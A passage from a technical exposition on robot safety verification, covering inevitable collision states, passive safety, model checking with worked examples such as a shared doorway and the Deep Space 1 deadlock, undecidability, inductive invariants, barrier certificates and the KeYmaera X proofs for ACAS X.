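He did not test the conjecture. It is plausible, since museum visitors can easily step aside for a slow machine, but his analysis shows only that the methods permit collisions, not how often they would occur. It still gives a reason to distrust a collision-free record in a museum as evidence of safety in a warehouse, where people may be carrying boxes and looking elsewhere. His verdicts apply to the methods as they stood in 2007. Two years later, *Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Schemes for Dynamic Environments* (Martinez-Gomez and Fraichard, 2009) evaluated a dynamic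 window extended to changing surroundings.

### Inevitable collision states and the maximal safe set

Fraichard and Asama had already given the doomed states a name in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). A state s is an *inevitable collision state* when

for every way of acting, there exists a time at which the system, starting from s, is in collision.

The time may differ from one way of acting to another. For the robot 60 metres from the approaching object, it is 1.75 seconds with full acceleration and 2.54 seconds with full braking. Negating the definition swaps "for every" and "there exists":

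there exists a way of acting such that, for every later time, the system is not in collision.

The states that satisfy this condition form the *maximal safe set*. Every other state is an inevitable collision state, including any state already in collision. For a robot facing a wall, Derajić gives the maximal safe set exactly. It contains every state outside the wall in which the robot is at rest or moving away, and every state in which it is moving towards the wall with a gap of at least v²/(2a).

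For more complicated systems, the inevitable collision states can look quite unlike the obstacles that cause them. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) describes a small aeroplane that flies into a cave with a network of corridors. If the plane has no room to turn round, every state inside the cave may be an inevitable collision state, and so may every state outside from which the plane cannot avoid flying in. A car that drives into a dead-end alley and cannot reverse is also trapped, but it is not in an inevitable collision state, because it can stop and remain there without hitting anything.

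A system in the maximal safe set can stay safe, but it is not guaranteed to. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 41 metres from a wall, is in the set, but it must start braking within a twentieth of a second to avoid a collision. Safety filters override actions that would take a system out of such a set.

A proof that no reachable state is unsafe also rules out inevitable collision states. If the system could reach one, every continuation from it would end in a collision, so that collision would be reachable too. The proof for the toy car on a dry road covered the whole future, so it also showed that the car never gets too close to stop. A check that covers only a few seconds does not show this, because the collision could come later.

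The same idea applies to requirements other than avoiding collisions, such as staying within a speed limit. Mathematicians call the set of states from which a system can satisfy its constraints forever the *viability kernel*, and *Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* uses it for robots that must satisfy several constraints at once.

### Acting without knowing the disturbance

Wind, slippery patches and other disturbances add another "for every" to the definition, and its position matters. Robust safety requires that

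there exists a policy such that, for every allowed disturbance and every later time, the system is not in collision.

A *policy* is a rule that chooses each action from what has happened so far. It can respond to a gust of wind once the gust has begun, but it cannot use information about future gusts. If the definition instead required that a suitable course of action exist for every disturbance, the system could choose that course using information about all future gusts.

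*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated car whose steering is sometimes reversed. In one situation, turning right takes the car clear of a round obstacle if the steering works normally but can take it into the obstacle if the steering reverses. Driving straight on is safe in both cases. When the car is instead heading directly for the obstacle, it could turn away in time if it knew at each moment whether its steering was reversed. Because it does not know, any turn may go the opposite way, and no single policy is certain to avoid the obstacle.

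Derajić writes the condition in the other order, with the disturbance first, but the disturbance can still depend on what the robot does because it is a response rule rather than a fixed sequence.

### Escaping every obstacle at once

A safety check must consider all obstacles together, because a car may be able to avoid each one separately but not all of them at once. Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 35 metres from two lorries stalled side by side across both lanes. It can't stop in 35 metres, but it can change lanes in 30. If only the left lorry were there, the car could move to the right lane, and if only the right lorry were there, it could move to the left. With both there, it can't avoid a collision, but a program that checked the lorries one at a time would find each of them avoidable.

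A state can therefore be an inevitable collision state for several obstacles together without being one for any of them alone. Fraichard shows this by adding a second plate to the compactor, one that arrives later and further to the left. From some positions, the robot has time to get out from under the first plate, but only into a place that the second plate will reach before the robot can leave.

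### Why absolute safety is impossible

If a robot knows how everything around it will move and has enough time to compute, it can stay out of inevitable collision states and never collide. On a real street, it does not know what other road users will do, and parked vans and corners hide some of them.

Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi (2011), in *Relaxing the Inevitable Collision State Concept*, assume only that nothing moves faster than some known speed. If a pedestrian can go anywhere at up to V metres per second, their possible positions after t seconds fill a disc of radius Vt metres. The robot must also treat every point at the edge of its view as if a pedestrian were there, since someone it cannot see may be about to appear.

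Suppose the robot can see 60 metres in all directions, the whole area is empty, and nothing moves faster than 10 metres per second. The radius of the area that is certain to stay empty shrinks by 10 metres every second and reaches zero after six seconds. From then on, an object could be anywhere, including at the robot's position. No plan is certain to avoid a collision for more than six seconds, so in this model every state is an inevitable collision state.

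This reasoning applies to plans fixed in advance. A robot that keeps observing its surroundings can do better, and in some special cases that is enough to avoid collisions. Bouraine and colleagues cite a proof that a robot can always avoid objects flying through space in straight lines at constant speed, provided that it is faster than all of them and does not start in the "shadow" of one. Another result guarantees that a robot can avoid objects moving arbitrarily on a flat surface, but only if the robot's top speed is a sufficient multiple of theirs.

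Neither result helps a robot at the end of a blind alley when a lorry drives in and does not stop, or one surrounded by people walking towards it. No program could prevent those collisions, so *absolute motion safety*, the guarantee that no collision ever takes place whatever others do, is impossible in general. Fraichard (2015) reaches this conclusion in *Motion Safety with People* for robots that share their space with people.

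One response is to estimate risk instead of seeking certainty. Althoff, Althoff and colleagues argue in *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments* that a robot that avoids every possible inevitable collision state in a crowd has to stop and wait too often. Instead, they estimate the probability of a collision from each state, so the robot can keep moving if its operator accepts a certain risk. Fraichard objects that minimising risk does not give a strict guarantee. He adds that in long forecasts, the growing disc of a pedestrian's possible positions eventually covers the whole area, while a probability spread over an ever larger area becomes so low at each point that the pedestrian seems to be nowhere. He would rather have a weaker guarantee that still holds strictly than no guarantee.

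### Being at rest when it happens

*Passive motion safety* guarantees that the robot is at rest whenever a collision occurs. Bouraine and colleagues call a state passively safe if the robot can brake to a stop before anything can hit it. The check can end once the robot has stopped, so the horizon is only the braking time. In the running example this is four seconds, too short for the discs to fill the whole area.

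Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give a distance that is sufficient when other objects can move at up to V metres per second, and a machine-checked proof that it works. Without the extra margin they add for the robot's reaction time, the distance is

v² / (2a) + V · v / a.

The first term is the distance the robot travels while braking, and the second is the distance an object can travel in the same time. With the numbers above, each is 40 metres, so the robot has to keep more than 80 metres away. Getting away from the object altogether required 90 metres.

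The formula also gives the maximum safe speed for a given sensor range. A robot that can see 60 metres, among objects that move at up to 10 metres per second, can travel at about 16 metres per second and still stop in time. It does not need a separate model of the space beyond its view, because anything there must cross the edge of that view before it can reach the robot.

If everything that moves is passively safe, no collisions occur, because at least one object in any collision must be moving, and that object would have broken its guarantee to be at rest when a collision happens. Fraichard considers it reasonable to assume that people also try to avoid collisions, but this does not guarantee that they will succeed, for example when a driver is looking at a phone.

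Passive safety does not minimise the harm from a collision. Suppose the object approaching at 10 metres per second is 85 metres away and will not stop. If the robot brakes and stays stopped, it comes to rest 5 metres from the object, which hits it half a second later at 10 metres per second. If the robot reverses instead, the object still catches it, but they collide at a relative speed of only about 7 metres per second. This gentler collision violates passive safety because the robot is moving when it happens.

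A passively safe robot may also stop just round a blind bend, where an approaching driver cannot avoid it. Mitsch and colleagues also verified *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. Suppose an approaching driver reacts one second after the robot has stopped and then brakes at 5 metres per second every second. The driver travels 10 metres before braking and 10 more while braking, so the robot must start stopping about 100 metres away instead of 80. Passive friendly safety protects the robot only from drivers who are paying attention and mean no harm.

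Both guarantees assume that the robot can stop and that being at rest is safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, though it may be able to circle in a clear area. For most factory machines, a protective stop cuts the power and the machine coasts to a harmless standstill. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a walking humanoid falls over if its power is cut. It has to keep balancing to stand still, so even its safe state depends on its control software.

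## Checking every reachable state of a finite model

A robot's control software often only has to distinguish a limited number of situations, such as whether a doorway is free or a battery is low. If a model has finitely many states, a computer can find and check every state the system can reach. This is *model checking* in its simplest form. Clarke writes in *Model Checking* that he developed it with his students Emerson and Sistla in the early 1980s. Queille and Sifakis independently developed a similar technique in Grenoble at about the same time. Model checking is still the most common formal method in robotics research. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, found it in 130 of the 181 papers surveyed, compared with 18 for theorem proving.

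### The search

The algorithm keeps a list of visited states and works outward from the start:

1. Put every starting state on the list.
2. Pick a state on the list whose successors are still unknown, and compute all of them.
3. Add any successors that are not yet on the list.
4. Go back to step 2 until no such state is left.

If an unsafe state turns up at any point, the search stops, and the path that led there is a counterexample.

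The same procedure can handle a whole set at a time. Let Post(R) be the set of states that the system can reach in one step from some state in R. The search then computes

R₀ = Start,  Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ ∪ Post(Rᵢ),

and ends when Rᵢ₊₁ = Rᵢ. In a finite model it has to end, because every earlier round adds at least one state and there are only so many to add.

When the search ends without finding an unsafe state, the list contains every starting state and every successor of every state on it. A behaviour that begins on the list is therefore still on it after one step, after two, and after any number of steps. Since no state on the list is unsafe, no behaviour ever reaches an unsafe state, even if it goes on for ever. (Proofs by invariant apply the same argument to sets that are too large to list.)

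Checking a finite list of states can cover infinitely many behaviours because each state includes everything that affects what can happen next. Two behaviours that reach the same state by different routes have the same possible futures, so the search needs to explore those futures only once. If the model leaves out something that affects the future, such as brake wear, it represents situations with different futures as the same state.

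### Two robots and a doorway

Suppose two robots, A and B, share a doorway that has room for only one of them. Each robot is outside the doorway, has checked that it is clear, or is inside it. A robot that is outside may check the doorway, and the check succeeds if the other robot is not inside. A robot that has checked may enter, and a robot that is inside may leave. The robots act one at a time, in any order. The state is unsafe if both robots are inside.

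Starting with both robots outside, the search finds these states:

| Steps from the start | New states (A, B) |
|---|---|
| 0 | outside, outside |
| 1 | checked, outside; outside, checked |
| 2 | inside, outside; checked, checked; outside, inside |
| 3 | inside, checked; checked, inside |
| 4 | inside, inside |

All nine combinations are reachable, including the unsafe one. The counterexample has four steps: A checks, B checks, A enters, B enters. Both checks were correct when made, but B's was out of date by the time B acted on it.

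If checking and entering are one indivisible step, for example because a robot has to take a lock that only one robot can hold, then either A or B can enter from the start. While one is inside, the other cannot enter, so the only possible change is for the first to leave, which returns the model to the start. The search finds no states other than the empty doorway, A inside and B inside, which proves that the robots never meet in the doorway. These three states cover all 2⁵⁰ orders, more than a quadrillion, in which fifty passages can happen, since either robot can go next whenever the doorway is empty.

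Ordinary tests could easily miss the fault in the first design. Suppose each robot enters one millisecond after checking and uses the doorway once a minute, at a random moment. Both end up inside only if their checks fall within a millisecond of each other, which happens about once every 30,000 minutes, or three weeks. A day of testing has less than a 5% chance of revealing the fault. If the test script always sends B half a minute after A, the fault never appears.

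### A missed signal on Deep Space 1

A fault of this kind stopped a NASA experiment in May 1999. The Remote Agent, an early AI program for controlling spacecraft, had taken charge of the probe Deep Space 1. Less than a day later, one of the program's components stopped working because two of its processes were each waiting for an event that only the other could provide. More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not revealed the problem, according to *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues.

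Two years earlier, the NASA group had used the model checker SPIN on another part of the same component and found five errors. One had the same pattern as the later failure. A process checked whether anything had changed since it last looked and, if not, went to sleep until the next signal. If a change came between the check and the sleep, the process slept through it. The group suggested making the check and the wait indivisible, which is also the fix for the doorway.

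The models had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and each search took at most 20 seconds. Most of the work went into building the models. Reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model took about 12 person-weeks.

This is good evidence that exhaustive search finds faults that tests miss, since the same fault later occurred in flight. It also shows how narrow the result of a search can be, because the group had searched every state of its models, but the models did not include the code that failed in space.

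### State explosion

With twenty robots instead of two, the doorway model has 3²⁰ states, or about 3.5 billion, and each further robot triples the number. A model with ten variables that can each take 100 values has 10²⁰ states. A computer that checked a million states per second would need about an hour for the twenty-robot model and about three million years for the ten-variable model. Storing one bit for each of the 10²⁰ states would take 12.5 million terabytes.

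This growth is called *state explosion*. *Symbolic Model Checking* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) notes that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components running at the same time, and puts the limit for published methods that listed states individually at 10⁸ reachable states. Computers have much more memory today, but a thousandfold increase makes room for only six more robots.

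The search visits only the reachable states, which can be far fewer than the total. If the twenty robots check and enter in one step, only 21 states are reachable, one with all the robots outside and 20 with exactly one inside. If checking and entering are separate steps, all 3.5 billion states are reachable, but a search that works outward one step at a time finds two robots inside after visiting at most about 10,000 states. The search takes the most work when a system is safe and has many reachable states, because it has to visit all of them before stopping.

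Engineers can also keep a model small from the start. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) models a robot that inspects nuclear stores. A supervising component slows or stops the robot when radiation rises. The component distinguishes only three levels of radiation, and its model has 209 states. A complete search showed that the model can never get stuck. The scenario was illustrative, and the paper leaves checks on a running robot to future work.

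### Covering many states at once

*Symbolic* model checking describes a set of states by a rule instead of listing its members. Burch and colleagues used *binary decision diagrams*, which work like flow charts in which yes-or-no questions about a state lead to the answer "in the set" or "not in the set". For example, the twenty robots have 11,534,336 states in which at most one is inside. The diagram for this set covers the robots in turn, with questions about whether each is inside, and its branches need to record only whether an earlier robot was. It therefore contains fewer than 40 questions.

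The computer calculates the successors of the whole set directly from the diagram. For a fixed order of questions, each set has exactly one diagram in reduced form, so the computer can immediately check whether a round has added any states. Burch and colleagues reported checking models with more than 10²⁰ states this way and illustrated the method on a simple pipelined circuit.

Symbolic search is exact, but the diagrams can become too large. Their size depends heavily on the order of the questions. For example, a diagram for the set of states in which two 20-digit binary numbers are equal needs about 60 questions if it compares the numbers digit by digit. If it goes through the whole first number before starting on the second, it needs a separate branch for each of about a million values. For some sets of states, no order gives a small diagram.

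*Abstraction* merges states into groups. The computer counts group B as a successor of group A if at least one state in A can lead to a state in B in one step. Every real behaviour then corresponds to a path through the groups, so the groups that the search reaches over-approximate the reachable set.

Suppose each of the two robots at the doorway also has one of 100 battery levels, which multiplies the number of states by 10,000. The robots check and enter in one step, and their batteries do not affect who may enter. An engineer might first ignore both the batteries and the position of robot B, which leaves two groups, "A outside" and "A inside". The second group includes states in which B is inside too, so the search reports a possible collision. The computer then checks the reported path in the full model and finds it impossible, because neither robot can enter while the other is inside.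 It therefore splits "A inside" according to whether B is inside and searches again. This time it finds no path to a collision and reaches only two groups, which cover all of the up to 30,000 reachable states.

This procedure is called *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*. Abstraction loses precision and so causes false alarms, which refinement removes by splitting groups into smaller ones. In the worst case, the splitting continues until the abstraction saves nothing. A more serious problem arises if someone simplifies a model by hand and removes behaviours that the real system has. Havelund and colleagues made most of their simplifications informally and acknowledged that they might have left out errors, although every error they found in the model was also in the program.

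*Partial-order reduction* shortens the search when the order of some steps makes no difference. If ten robots in ten separate rooms each take one step, the steps can happen in 3,628,800 orders, which pass through 1,024 different states. All these orders end in the same state, so the search can try just one of them, which passes through 11 states. This shortcut doesn't work for "A enters" and "B checks" at the doorway, because B's check succeeds only if it comes first.

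The reduced search skips states, and one of them could be the bad outcome. If the requirement forbids robot 3 from moving before robot 7, a search that tries only one order may never reach the violation. The method has to try different orders of any steps whose order matters to the requirement. Burch and colleagues note that the method reduces only the state explosion caused by interleaving. It does not help with a circuit whose parts all change at once.

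### Checking a limited number of steps

*Bounded model checking* looks for a violation within a chosen number of steps, k. It expresses the question as one logical formula about the states s₀ to sₖ:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ)).

The formula is true when the first state is a starting state, each state can follow the one before, and at least one of them is bad. A program called a *SAT solver* then searches for values that make the formula true. Any such values give a counterexample. If the solver proves that there are none, the system cannot reach a bad state in its first k steps.

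The result proves nothing about step k + 1. For the doorway with separate steps, the formula has no solution for k = 3, but for k = 4 it has a solution in which both robots are in the doorway. The robot planner that looked only two seconds ahead had the same weakness.

A bound is enough if every reachable state lies within that many steps of the start. In a model with N states, N − 1 steps always suffice, because a shortest path never visits the same state twice. Eight steps would therefore be enough for the doorway model, but for a model with 10²⁰ states this bound is too large to be useful. Engineers use bounded checking mainly to find short counterexamples in models too large to search completely.

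### A drone that fails to land

Many robots choose their next action with a *behaviour tree*. At each regular signal, called a tick, the robot works through the tree from its root. Some nodes check a condition, such as the battery level, some carry out an action, and others determine which branch to try next. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates such trees into finite models and checks them symbolically.

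In one example, the tool proved that a drone with a tree of more than 30 nodes always stays within its height limit. The model has about 3 × 10¹⁵ possible states, of which about 7.5 million are reachable, and the check took 87 seconds. An earlier tool failed to finish the corresponding check within five minutes.

The researchers also checked whether the drone always starts to land when its battery is critical, and found a counterexample. When the battery runs low, the drone begins a navigation task. At the next tick, the tree resumes the unfinished task without checking the battery again, so the drone does not land if the battery has become critical. The earlier work had not flagged this problem because the original specification did not require a check of the battery. Even an exhaustive search of the reachable states finds only the violations that someone has specified.

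The proof about height covers the drone's decisions in a simplified world. Positions and heights are whole numbers on a grid, actions have no durations of their own, and nodes cannot run truly in parallel. The surroundings change only between ticks, so the model treats everything within a tick as a single indivisible step. It therefore excludes cases where the battery becomes critical between a check and an action in the same tick. The same assumption made the doorway safe, and anyone applying the result to a real drone has to justify it.

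The assumption also makes checking much faster. A test tree with 263 nodes took 0.11 seconds to check with each tick as one step, and 53 seconds with every node followed separately.

In another experiment, a neural network chose the drone's moves on a 10-by-10 grid with obstacles. The network's inputs, the drone's position and its goal, have only 10,000 combinations, so the tool ran the network on all of them and stored the outputs in a table. It proved that neither of two such networks ever steers the drone into an obstacle, but one of them, which was 99.95% accurate on its training data, can leave the drone stopped short of its goal for ever. A search can find liveness failures like this because any endless run of a finite model must revisit a state, so a failure to arrive appears as a loop. Larger or continuous inputs would need other methods, since the table has a row for every combination.

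### Why no procedure works for every system

A program that can use unlimited memory has infinitely many possible states, and reachability for such programs is *undecidable*, which means that no procedure can determine for every such program whether it reaches a bad state. If such a procedure existed, it could also be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. We could take any program that cannot cause the bad outcome itself and add a final instruction that does. The new program would reach the bad outcome exactly when the original program finishes.

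Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a search of their states always ends. But even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents, which is far too many to check one by one.

Robots also have quantities that change continuously, such as position and speed. A *hybrid automaton* combines such quantities with a finite number of modes, each with its own rules for how they change. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) describe a tank whose water level falls by 2 to 4 centimetres per second or rises by 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They prove that reachability is decidable for automata with such ranges if the model never compares two quantities that follow different rates, and if it resets a quantity whenever its range of rates changes. A real tank breaks the second condition because turning the valve does not instantly change the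 water level.

Without either condition, the problem becomes undecidable, even for models with only ordinary clocks and one stopwatch, a clock that can be paused. The proof shows that such a model can simulate a machine with two counters, each of which can hold any whole number. That machine can carry out any computation, so no procedure can always determine whether it will halt. A continuous quantity can replace a counter because it can take infinitely many values within a limited range. For example, a model could represent the number n as 1/2ⁿ and add one by halving the quantity. Mitra notes in *Reachability analysis* that safety properties therefore cannot be verified automatically for this class of models as a whole.

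*Timed automata*, whose only continuous quantities are clocks, are decidable if the conditions for changing mode use only rational numbers. *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999) shows that they become undecidable if the conditions may use both 1 and √2. Decidable timed automata are already useful for robots. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) describes how Dust and colleagues modelled ROS 2, software that many robots use to pass messages between programs, and used the model checker UPPAAL to look for delays and overflowing buffers.

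Undecidability rules out a single procedure that accepts every system in a class and always returns the right answer. Particular systems can still be proved safe, even some with infinitely many states, such as the toy car on a dry road. A tool for a class of undecidable problems can succeed on many systems if it is allowed to run forever, return "cannot tell" or require human help on others.

Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, verified a model of the controller that steers a car along a planned path in Autoware, an open-source program for self-driving cars. The model combines separate control decisions with continuous motion, so it is a hybrid system with infinitely many states. Ishii used a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof as a person develops it, to prove that the modelled car stays within set margins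 of the planned position and speed. Ishii also monitored how well the real software matched the model in simulated drives, but did not prove that it always behaves like the model. In these drives, the car reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres.

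## Invariants: one argument for unlimited futures

The finished list of states from a search proves a model safe because no step leads off the list. The proof doesn't depend on how the list was made, so an engineer can skip the search, guess a set of states, even an infinite one, and check that no step leads out of it.

A condition I on states is an *inductive invariant* when

1. every starting state satisfies I;
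2. every possible step from a state that satisfies I leads to another state that satisfies I;
3. no unsafe state satisfies I.

In the notation of the search, these are Start ⊆ I, Post(I) ⊆ I and I ∩ Unsafe = ∅.

Induction then gives the same conclusion as for the list. The first state of any behaviour satisfies I, and whenever one state satisfies I, so does the next. Every state therefore satisfies I, so none is unsafe. The argument does not depend on the length of the behaviour or the choices made along the way, so the engineer can cover all behaviours by checking only single states and single steps.

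### A car that can always stop

Let a car be d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second, with brakes that slow it smoothly by b metres per second every second. The unsafe states are those with d below zero, so a car that comes to rest just touching the wall counts as safe. (To rule out the touch as well, replace "at least" with "more than" throughout.)

The obvious candidate, "the distance is positive", fails because not every step preserves it, although it holds at the start and excludes every unsafe state. If the car is one metre from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, with b = 5, a tenth of a second of full braking would still carry it 1.975 metres, so it would hit the wall.

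A car that always brakes early may never get into that state. The condition "the distance is positive" would then be true in every reachable state, but the check would still fail because the condition alone does not exclude that state. Mitra points out that a failed check shows only that induction cannot establish this particular condition. The usual remedy is to strengthen the condition until every step preserves it.

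Here the missing information is the stopping distance, so the stronger candidate is

d ≥ v² / (2b).

After s seconds of braking the speed is v − bs, and the distance has shrunk by vs − bs²/2. The stopping distance is now

(v − bs)² / (2b) = v² / (2b) − (vs − bs²/2),

so it has shrunk by exactly the same amount. The margin, d − v²/(2b), stays constant while the car brakes, and if it was not negative before the step it is not negative afterwards. Better grip than b only makes the margin grow. The third condition holds too, since a distance of at least v²/(2b) cannot be below zero. This proves the braking car safe for every starting speed, every sufficient distance and every value of b.

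A much cruder invariant can also work. Mitra proves an emergency brake safe by adding a timer to the model that counts the steps spent braking. Each braking step adds one to the timer and takes a fixed amount a off the speed v, so the timer plus v/a never exceeds the initial speed divided by a. At 20 metres per second with a = 5, braking therefore lasts at most four one-second steps, and the car covers at most 4 × 20 = 80 metres. That is twice the distance the smoothly braking car needs, but the proof is short. Working through it also reveals the assumption that safety depends on, which is how far away the car must notice the obstacle. Mitra considers finding such assumptions a valuable side effect of verification.

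### The half-second before the brakes

Real controllers accelerate as well as brake. Suppose the controller decides at least once every t seconds whether to accelerate at A or brake at b. Once it chooses to accelerate, it may be unable to brake for the next t seconds, so it needs a rule for when accelerating is safe.

During those t seconds the car covers vt + At²/2 metres, and the distance to the wall shrinks by that much. The car also ends up faster, at v + At, and its stopping distance grows to

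(v + At)² / (2b) = v² / (2b) + (A/b)(vt + At²/2).

So each metre driven while accelerating costs one metre of distance and A/b metres of extra stopping distance. The margin survives if, at the moment of decision,

d ≥ v² / (2b) + (A/b + 1)(vt + At²/2).

With v = 20, b = 5, A = 2 and t = 0.5, the car must be at least 40 + 1.4 × 10.25 = 54.35 metres away.

The invariant is still d ≥ v²/(2b), and the proof now has two cases. If the controller brakes, the margin stays constant. If it accelerates, the test ensures that enough margin remains at the next decision, whether that comes at the end of the round or sooner. Since both choices preserve the invariant, so does every sequence of them, regardless of how the controller chooses.

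If the controller ignores the reaction time, it accelerates whenever the car is at least 40 metres away. Starting from exactly 40 metres, the car accelerates for half a second. It is then 29.75 metres from the wall, travelling at 21 metres per second, and needs 44.1 metres to stop. Even under full braking, it hits the wall at about 12 metres per second, or 43 km/h. A proof attempt reveals the error without a test drive, because the second condition fails for the step that begins at 40 metres.

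Fulton and Platzer's *Safe AI for CPS* gives a version of the test that allows for a disturbance, such as a slope or a tailwind, that can increase the car's acceleration by up to a fixed amount. The engineer adds that amount to A and subtracts it from b. If it is half a metre per second squared, the required distance rises from 54.35 to about 60.5 metres. Fulton and Platzer argue that even a disturbance with a probability of only 5% can't safely be ignored, because it might still occur at some point in a long drive.

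### Barrier certificates

Continuous motion has no "next state", so the second condition needs a different form. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that gives every state a number, with zero as the border between the states the system can reach and those it must not. Suppose the state z changes at the rate f(z). Then B has to satisfy

B(z) < 0 for every starting state z,

B(z) > 0 for every unsafe state z,

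∇B(z) · f(z) < 0 for every state z with B(z) = 0.

The expression in the last line is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. A behaviour that starts with B below zero can reach the unsafe set only if B passes through zero. B would have to be rising or momentarily level when it reached zero, which the third condition rules out.

Relaxing the third condition to "not rising where B is zero" would be unsound. If a point moves to the right at constant speed and B(x) = x³, then B is momentarily level at x = 0, but the point still crosses into the region where B is positive. It is sufficient that B never rises in any state, and many certificates satisfy this simpler condition. For the braking car, B = v²/(2b) − d stays constant as long as the car brakes, and it is negative at the start if the car starts with some margin.

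For an example with two variables, take a drone that hovers beside a wall. Let x be its distance in metres from its target position, measured towards the wall, and v its speed in that direction. The wall is at x = 2. The drone starts with x between −1 and 1 and v between −0.5 and 0.5, and its controller pushes it back according to

x′ = v,  v′ = −x − v,

where the dash marks a rate of change. Try B = x² + v² − 2. At the start B is at most 1.25 − 2 = −0.75, and at or beyond the wall it is at least 4 − 2 = 2. Its rate of change is

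2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v²,

which is never positive. The drone therefore never reaches the wall, and nobody had to solve the equations of motion to find that out.

Now add gusts of wind w of up to 0.5 metres per second squared in either direction, so that v′ = −x − v + w. The rate of change of B becomes 2v(w − v), which is positive when, for example, v = 0.25 and w = 0.5. The certificate fails, but the drone is still safe, as a different function shows:

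B = x² + xv + v² − 2.

It is at most −0.25 at the start and at least 1 at or beyond the wall. Where B is zero, it changes at the rate −2 + (x + 2v)w. Because

4(x² + xv + v²) − (x + 2v)² = 3x²

is never negative, x + 2v lies between −2.83 and 2.83 there. The rate is therefore at most −2 + 0.5 × 2.83, or about −0.6, and the drone never touches the wall in any sequence of gusts.

### Where the candidates come from

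A computer can search for arguments like the identity in the last step. The engineer chooses a general form for B, such as a polynomial of degree four, and leaves the coefficients open. Each of the three conditions then requires a polynomial to be nonnegative on some region. That is hard to decide in general, so the computer uses a stronger condition, that the polynomial, adjusted by terms that account for the region, is a sum of squares, as 3x² is. Finding suitable coefficients then becomes a *sum-of-squares program*, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve efficiently at moderate size.

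The method misses some certificates because some polynomials that are never negative are not sums of squares. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree four has 15 coefficients in two variables and 1,001 in ten. Because the software works with rounded numbers, careful users check its answer again in exact arithmetic.

Another approach is to train a neural network to act as B. The training program picks many states, measures how badly the network violates the conditions at each, and adjusts the network until the violations disappear. The network then fits the chosen states but may still violate the conditions at others. The first drone function is an example of this problem. If gusts reach only 0.01 metres per second squared, the function rises only at speeds between 0 and 0.01 metres per second, and is exactly level at 0. Samples at speeds of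 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on therefore all pass, even though the claim that the function never rises is false.

A learned candidate therefore goes to a solver, a program that searches for any state where a condition fails. If the solver finds one, the training program adds it to its samples and tries again. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the candidate becomes a certificate. This approach is attractive because the method that produces candidates can be unreliable, provided the solver's check is sound.

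Samari and colleagues describe a way to make certificates easier to find for systems that move in steps. A *k-inductive* certificate may rise for up to k − 1 steps, by a limited amount each time, as long as it is no higher after every k steps than before them. Its values on the unsafe set must then be far enough above its starting values to allow for the temporary rises. They also note that for systems with randomness, a function that does not rise on average can still bound the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

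### One proof for every car

The proof about the accelerating car mixed two kinds of reasoning, about decisions and about motion. *KeYmaera X* is a theorem prover built for such hybrid systems. It implements *differential dynamic logic*, which Platzer, in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, presents as a means of proving that all runs of a system satisfy a safety property. The user writes the system as a short program that can set variables, choose between alternatives, test conditions, follow a differential equation for some time, and repeat. The claim to prove has the form

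init → [(ctrl; plant)*] req.

The brackets mean "after every run of", and the star means "repeated any number of times". So if init holds at the start, the formula means that req holds no matter how many times the controller (ctrl) and the physical system (plant) alternate, and whatever each does within the model.

Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, explain how the earlier version of the prover breaks such a claim into pieces. A choice between two alternatives gives one claim for each. A repetition gives the three conditions of an inductive invariant. For a differential equation, the prover either substitutes the solution or checks rates of change, much as with a barrier certificate. This leaves a statement about real numbers, their sums and their products, and an algorithm can always decide whether it is true. However, the algorithm's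 running time can grow doubly exponentially, and proofs often stall at this step.

Their example is a car that has to stop at a stop sign, and its invariant is the one above, with the sign in place of the wall. Because speeds, brakes and positions remain symbols, a single proof covers every car that fits the model. In the first version of the model, the controller takes over at the moment the margin runs out. This version is often easier to prove safe, but a real computer takes readings only at intervals. In a later version, the controller runs at least once in every fixed period, so the reaction time has to be included again. With a period of 50 milliseconds instead of half a second, the car in the wall example may accelerate until it is 41.4 metres from the wall rather than 54.35.

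### Checking the advice of ACAS X

The best-known use of the prover is in aircraft collision avoidance. When two planes come dangerously close, an onboard system tells the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) examined a version of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace the existing system. The bad outcome is a *near mid-air collision*, in which the planes come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

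ACAS X chooses its advice from a table of scores optimised in advance. Interpolation between the entries divides the space of encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many to put into a hybrid model directly. The researchers therefore left the table out of the proof. They worked out, for each kind of advice, the states from which following it is certain to prevent a near collision, and then compared the table's advice with those states.

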